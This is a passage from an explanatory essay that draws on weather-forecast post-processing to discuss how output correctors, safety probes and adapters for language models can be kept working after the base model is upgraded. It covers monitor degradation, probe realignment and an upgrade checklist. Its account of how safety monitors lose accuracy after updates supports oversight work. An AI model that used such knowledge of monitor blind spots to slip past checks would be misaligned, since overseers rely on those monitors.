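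Users do not report faults that the corrector hides, so the people who could repair the base model may not hear of them. The faults remain, and users will encounter them if someone switches the corrector off or an update stops it from recognising them. Stored raw outputs also show which component is responsible when corrected answers get worse, as raw forecasts did for the snow error of 2001.

Keeping these records creates a privacy risk, since they contain whatever private or harmful text the corrector removed. But strict limits on access can make faults harder to investigate. During the 2025 incident, Anthropic's privacy controls prevented engineers from examining the conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs, according to the passage Willison quotes. One compromise is to keep all records for a short time and a random sample for longer, and to give access only to the people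 who investigate faults. Each record should include the prompt, both outputs, the corrector's scores and the versions of both components.

When a corrector acts while the model writes, there is no complete uncorrected answer to store, because the base model continues from the corrected text. The overseer can instead store each sentence or set of logits before it is corrected, and can also rerun a small random share of requests with the corrector off, without releasing the results.

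## Repairing or replacing the corrector after a change

A developer needs data to refit a corrector, and data from a new model version are scarcest just after an upgrade. Weather services have dealt with this shortage in several ways, from continuing to run the old model to calculating new coefficients without any new forecasts.

### Keeping the old model running

When the US service replaced its Eta model on June 20, 2006, it kept an interim version of Eta running twice a day only to provide input for the old MOS equations. Antolik and Baker report that the service did not distribute the interim model's own output. Forecasters therefore could not look at the raw forecast behind a correction before deciding whether to trust it. The replacement equations did not arrive until December 2008, so for two and a half years the service used computing time on the old model, and people who relied on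 these MOS forecasts got no benefit from the new one.

The interim run also differed from the old system because its starting conditions came from the new one. Even this option did not keep the base model completely frozen.

A company that holds a language model's weights can keep an old version running in the same way. Its customers can keep using that version only as long as the company offers it.

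### Refitting on old and new forecasts together

The laboratory that maintains the equations began work on replacements in mid-2007. As a rule of thumb, it needed two seasons of data from a stable model, but it had only one cool season from the new model, and a large set of changes on December 19, 2006, had split that season in half.

Antolik and Baker tested whether adding old Eta forecasts to a short training sample would reduce errors. They fitted temperature and dew point equations to the first half of the 2006–07 cool season, first alone and then with half a season or a whole season of Eta forecasts from the previous winter. On the second half of the 2006–07 season, the equations fitted to the mixed samples had smaller errors than those fitted to the half-season alone.

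They then built a full prototype from one cool season of each model and tested it at 335 stations. Its temperature and dew point forecasts were more accurate than those from the old equations applied to the new model, and about as accurate as the official Eta forecasts. The new equations made little difference to forecasts of the chance of rain.

Mixing helped only slightly once a full season of new data was available. In a test on the following winter, which neither set of equations had been fitted to, the equations fitted only to the new model's single season had slightly larger errors than the prototype, by no more than 0.2°F.

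For the 2001 upgrade, Erickson and colleagues fitted one set of equations to forecasts from 1997 to 2000, which mixed several model versions, and another to the more uniform forecasts of 1999 and 2000. When tested on the upgraded model's forecasts for April 14 to May 15, 2001, the equations from the shorter sample had the largest errors. Those from the longer sample did almost as well as the official equations, which used data going back to 1992. None of these samples included forecasts from the upgraded version, so the test shows that equations fitted to longer samples hold up better after an upgrade, but not how much adding a few weeks of new forecasts would have helped.

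A simple case shows when mixing helps. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the new version's bias, and the old version's bias differs from it by a fixed shift. The expected squared error of the estimate is:

(old data's share × shift)² + (random error)² / number of days

With a random error of 3°F and independent days, this gives:

| Training data | Shift of 0.5°F | Shift of 1°F |
|---|---|---|
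| 30 new days | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 30 new and 90 old days | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| The same, with each new day counted three times | 0.16 | 0.35 |

Data from before the change help if the shift is small and do harm if it is large. Antolik and Baker likewise expect mixing data from different model versions to work only while the versions' statistics remain "substantively similar". They would not combine forecasts from the regional and global US models.

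The method in the last row of the table uses all the data but gives new days more weight. This cuts the old data's share to half. Because the weights are unequal, the 120 days count as only 90 equally weighted ones. The method still does better than plain mixing for either shift.

### Canada's updateable equations

Canada has used this kind of weighting since September 14, 2000. Vallée and Wilson, in *Updateable Model Output Statistics*, describe a system that refits its equations about once a week for almost 800 locations. After a model upgrade, the system gives extra weight to the new version's forecasts while they are scarce, and includes older forecasts so the sample is large enough for stable equations.

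Frequent refitting takes little computation because a regression can be updated without the individual past cases. In the formula b = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀy, HᵀH and Hᵀy are sums over days. The system adds each new day's terms to the stored sums and solves for the coefficients again.

On September 11, 2001, the Canadian service changed how its model represents the land surface. Vallée and Wilson compared equations fitted only to the old version's forecasts with equations fitted to forecasts from both versions. They refitted the second set every week and tested both sets on the following week. The test covered January 3 to April 2, 2002, at about 220 stations. The old equations overcorrected the new model's temperature bias. The updated equations chose the correct cloud-amount category, out of four, more often than the old ones at all 16 lead times, by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points.

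The updated equations also relied more on the model's own surface temperature as a predictor, which suggests that the upgrade had made that temperature more accurate. A corrector that refits itself can therefore give modellers early evidence about a new version. But when its coefficients change every week, a test that an overseer ran last month applied to a slightly different corrector.

### Rolling windows

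A simpler method fits the correction only to a moving window of the most recent days. The correction then adapts to seasons and upgrades without anyone specifying what changed, but *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) warns that the window has to be wide enough for stable estimates.

The right width for the training window depends on the forecast and on how many parameters the corrector has to learn. When Baran and Mihalina trained a neural network to correct temperature forecasts on a rolling 40-day window, they had to use a smaller network to avoid overfitting. Rain needs far more data, because many days are dry and heavy rain is rare. *Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2019) reports that about 720 days was close to the best width for correcting rain forecasts with two standard methods, EMOS and Bayesian model averaging.

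A correction fitted to a short sample can make forecasts worse, as Neilley and Hanson found in *Are Model Output Statistics Still Needed?* They fitted corrections for 80 US cities to the first 100 days of 2003 and tested them on roughly the next 50. Averaged over forecasts up to eight days ahead, the raw temperature forecasts had a root-mean-square error of 2.96°C. Subtracting the average bias lowered it to 2.76°C, but a regression that could choose from about 35 predictors raised it to 3.13°C. Some of that increase may reflect the change of season, because the test period came later in the year than the training period.

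The simpler correction was not always better. The regression did best for the next day's temperatures. For wind speed, removing the bias increased the error from 2.14 to 2.24 metres per second, while a regression reduced it to 1.93. A developer with little data should start with the simplest correction but compare it with the raw output and a more complex correction.

A correction calculated over a window of recent days also lags behind a change. If an upgrade shifts the bias by 2°F, a 30-day window still contains 20 old days after ten days of new data, and its correction is off by about 1.3°F. The correction for a ten-day forecast lags even further, because the first new forecast can't be checked until ten days after the switch.

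Lang, Lerch and colleagues compared rolling windows with methods that use several years of data in *Remember the past* (2020), which tested temperature forecasts for central Europe. The methods using several years of data gave better forecasts in plains, foothills and mountains. They were usually better even across a change in the European ensemble system, so steadier estimates helped more than fast adaptation. A larger change could reverse this result, as in the table above.

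A short window can also repair an existing correction temporarily. After the 2001 upgrade made temperatures too cold, Erickson and colleagues adjusted the model's temperature fields before the equations used them:

adjusted forecast = today's forecast − (yesterday's 24-hour forecast for now − current analysis)

If yesterday's forecast for this morning was 2 degrees colder than the analysis, which is the model's estimate of the current weather, the system adds 2 degrees to today's forecasts at every lead time. In a one-month test, equations refitted to use these adjusted fields reduced the cold bias by about 1.5°F at all but the shortest lead time. However, a single day's error is partly chance, so the correction also adds noise. The laboratory was also testing a correction of the final MOS temperatures based on the past 30 days, but expected this method to be difficult to apply to rain and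 other infrequent events.

### Reforecasts

A weather service can create the missing data by running the new version on past dates. The observations for those dates already exist, so each reforecast gives a training pair immediately.

According to Demaeyer and Vannitsem, the European centre and the US service each produce hundreds of reforecasts a week, which takes a lot of computing and storage. *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* points out that the same computers could instead run the model at a higher resolution. A weather service therefore has to decide whether better correction is worth more than a better base model.

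The case for running more years of reforecasts is strongest for rare events. If a dangerous kind of storm affects a station on one day in 200, two years of daily reforecasts contain about four cases, while 30 years contain about 55. Changing the weights or the window cannot add cases to the shorter sample.

Antolik and Baker think most MOS equations don't need 20 to 30 years of reforecasts, and expect two or three years from the latest version to be enough. They also suggest running the model only every third or fourth day over a longer period. Three years of daily reforecasts and 12 years of reforecasts every fourth day both take about 1,100 runs, but the second set covers 12 winters and its cases are less alike. Either way, the reforecasts must come from exactly the version in use.

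### Calculating the new coefficients

If developers know exactly what they changed, they may be able to calculate the effect on the correction. Demaeyer and Vannitsem treat an upgrade as a small term, Ψ, added to the old model's equations. They then follow the difference δy that this term produces along each stored forecast from the old model:

rate of change of δy = J·δy + Ψ

J describes how small differences grow or shrink in the old model, and δy starts at zero. Averaging δy over many stored forecasts gives the shift in the mean forecast, and a similar average gives the change in variance. The developer then puts the new mean and variance into the formulas for α and β given earlier for upgrades.

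Suppose an upgrade adds 0.5°C of heating a day, and the model loses excess warmth at a rate of 25% a day. The mean forecast then shifts by:

(0.5 / 0.25) × (1 − e^(−0.25 × days))

That is 0.44°C after one day and 1.26°C after four. If the spread stays the same, the developer lowers α by β times the shift at each lead time, without running the new model.

Demaeyer and Vannitsem tested the method on a simplified two-layer atmosphere. In one experiment, the old version had 20% too much friction between the layers and the new version had 10% too much. Although the new version was closer to reality, the old coefficients failed completely on its forecasts. The coefficients calculated by the method worked almost as well as ones fitted to the new version, up to about four days ahead. Beyond that, a few extreme values of δy dominated the averages, and the number of forecasts needed grew exponentially.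 This limit mattered little in the simplified atmosphere, because even a freshly fitted correction stopped helping after about four days.

The method requires a good existing correction, a linearised version of the old model, and a small change that the developer can write as a formula. The experiments also left out errors in the starting state. More fundamentally, about 20 reforecasts with the new version gave equally good coefficients, as Demaeyer and Vannitsem acknowledge, so the method has yet to show an advantage over running the new model a few times.

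### Applying the same procedure to an AI weather model

In *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*, Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested a much larger change of base model. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology corrects physics-based forecasts with a system called IMPROVER. The researchers applied IMPROVER, with its settings unchanged, to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' AIFS, a neural network that forecasts the weather without simulating the physics. They only had to convert the AIFS output to a grid that IMPROVER could read.

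For each grid point and lead time, IMPROVER subtracts the average error of the previous 30 days. It then adjusts the forecast probabilities using how often events occurred over the same 30 days. Trotta and colleagues checked forecasts of temperature, dew point and wind at 569 stations from April to July 2024. Correction improved AIFS about as much as it improved the two physics-based forecasts from the same centre. In some cases, the corrected forecasts were as accurate as raw forecasts with a lead time at least a day shorter.

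The correction procedure carried over to AIFS, but IMPROVER estimated the parameters afresh from AIFS's own errors. The test is therefore no evidence that a correction fitted to one model works on another. It also covered only 16 weeks of autumn and winter and did not include rain.

IMPROVER works without redesign because each day's weather provides new measurements to fit. A language model's overseer could also reuse a procedure, but for most AI answers, somebody has to supply the equivalent of those measurements.

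### Realigning a probe without new labels

One repair for AI monitors avoids labelling altogether. Because fine-tuning usually moves a probe's signal without destroying it, Duan could make the old probes work again in three steps:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions and store both sets of activations.
2. Fit a map A that turns the new activations into the old ones as closely as possible.
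3. For each new prompt, apply A to the new model's activations and give the result to the old probe.

Duan tried this in 216 combinations of model, probe, update and layer. The probe still worked well enough in 105 of them, and realignment repaired it in the other 111. Maps fitted to shuffled pairs of activations failed, so the repair depended on pairing activations from the same prompt in both versions of the model.

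A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought AUC back above 0.70. This standard is lenient, and typical results exceeded it. The best realigned privacy probes reached an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates, and the best realigned probes for harmful requests slightly exceeded their original 0.951.

The method needs activations from both versions, so an overseer must collect the old ones while the old model is still available. It has been shown to work only for updates that keep the same architecture. The overseer should also reset the probe's threshold, because a restored AUC does not guarantee the old false-alarm rate. A corrector that edits activations would need a second map to convert its edits back to the new model's coordinates, which Duan did not test.

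### Carrying adapters to a new version

LoRA adapters are a form of retraining, but like correctors, they are small components that developers train on one frozen base model. Several groups have studied how to transfer them to other base models.

Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Heirloom*, studied adapters that learn one phone user's preferences. In their main test, the model chose one of 15 tags for a film as a particular user would. They followed 19 users through three changes of model generation and one refresh, which kept the architecture but changed the weights. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the old personal model:

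| Method | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini | Qwen3-4B refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General adapter for the new model | −15.4 | −12.1 | −13.7 | −14.3 |
| Copy of the old adapter | not possible | not possible | not possible | −7.2 |
| Old model as teacher, no labels | +1.9 | +0.6 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Retraining with the user's labels | +2.4 | +2.3 | +0.1 | −0.5 |

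The copied adapter loaded normally on the refreshed model but gave wrong answers to 23% of the questions previously answered correctly. Chen and colleagues implemented a published method for converting an adapter's weights to fit another model, and it did worse than copying. On the Phi upgrade, its accuracy was 8.9%, compared with 26.3% for the new model without an adapter. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) proposes another conversion method that needs no data or training, while *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) tries to train adapters from the start to work on later model versions.

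Chen and colleagues' own method runs the old personal model on up to 128 stored film descriptions and records the probability the model gives each tag. It then trains a new adapter, initialized from the general one, to match those probabilities. This doesn't require the user's original tags. For the larger Qwen model, the process took 38 minutes and used 20% of the battery on one phone.

An overseer who transfers a corrector this way should expect the teacher's mistakes to carry over too. Retraining with labels instead fixed more of the old model's errors, although in three of the four cases it also made more of the old model's right answers wrong. The old adapter had also been trained on the stored descriptions, so its answers largely matched the missing labels. When the new model wrote its own descriptions, accuracy ended 1.3 to 3.2 points below the old model's.

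If labelled data are still available, the old adapter can speed up retraining. *ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines the old adapter with the known change in the base model's weights, uses a small validation set to choose how much of each to include, and starts training from the result. Demaeyer and Vannitsem also use a known model change, but in *ReLoRA* it only helps set the starting point. On one language task, the new adapter reached 91% accuracy in 8 hours, compared with 71 hours when trained from scratch.

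That speed-up is partly due to the choice of 91% as the target. Training from scratch ended at only 91.6%, so it approached 91% slowly, and the speed-up would probably have been smaller with a lower target. The updates were also simulated by further training the same architecture with LoRA. Still, retraining can take a lot of computing for a company with many adapters. Xu and colleagues estimate that updating 2,000 of them at four hours each would take 8,000 hours on a single AI chip.

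### Rerunning stored prompts

Running stored prompts through a new language model is the counterpart of reforecasting, except that the new answers need new labels. Forecasters can compare a new weather model's output for a past date with the temperature already recorded, but a label for an old answer doesn't show whether a different new answer is faulty. If each review takes two minutes, labelling 3,000 new answers takes 100 hours.

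Some labels still apply after the model changes. The solution to a mathematics problem stays the same, programs can be checked with the same tests, and a harmful prompt is harmful whichever model receives it. A monitor that classifies prompts therefore takes less work to refit than a corrector that rewrites advice.

Old prompts can miss a new version's faults, so the developer should add a random sample of current requests. Based on the evidence from MOS, the developer should also keep older labelled examples in the training set but give them less weight. How well mixing old and new examples works for language model correctors is still an open question.

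### An upgrade checklist

1. **Before the switch, save what the old version can still provide.** Run both versions on the same prompts, and store the raw outputs, corrected outputs and any activations the corrector reads.

2. **Compare the new raw output with the output of the old corrector.** Count repairs and damage separately, and include the rare dangerous cases. If there are too many monitors to check at once, start with those most likely to fail. Duan trained a predictor on information available before each update. When there was time to recheck only 30% of the probes, its ranking found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives did.

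3. **Keep the old version in service if the corrector fails and the risk is serious.** Set a date for ending this arrangement, and let users see the raw output in the meantime.

4. **Try the cheapest repair that the data can support.** Reset a threshold or refit a single bias first. Realign a probe if both versions are available. Refit a larger corrector only with enough labelled cases, using old data if the versions are similar.

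5. **Test the repaired corrector on cases that played no part in the repair.** Give it a new version number, since earlier test results no longer apply to it.

6. **Remove the corrector if it no longer helps.** Suppose it repairs 50% of wrong answers and spoils 2% of right ones. Once the base model is right more than about 96% of the time, the corrector lowers accuracy, and only especially serious faults could justify keeping it. Developers should plan for this from the start, as correctors do reach the end of their use. The US National Weather Service dropped its ensemble MOS product in 2019.
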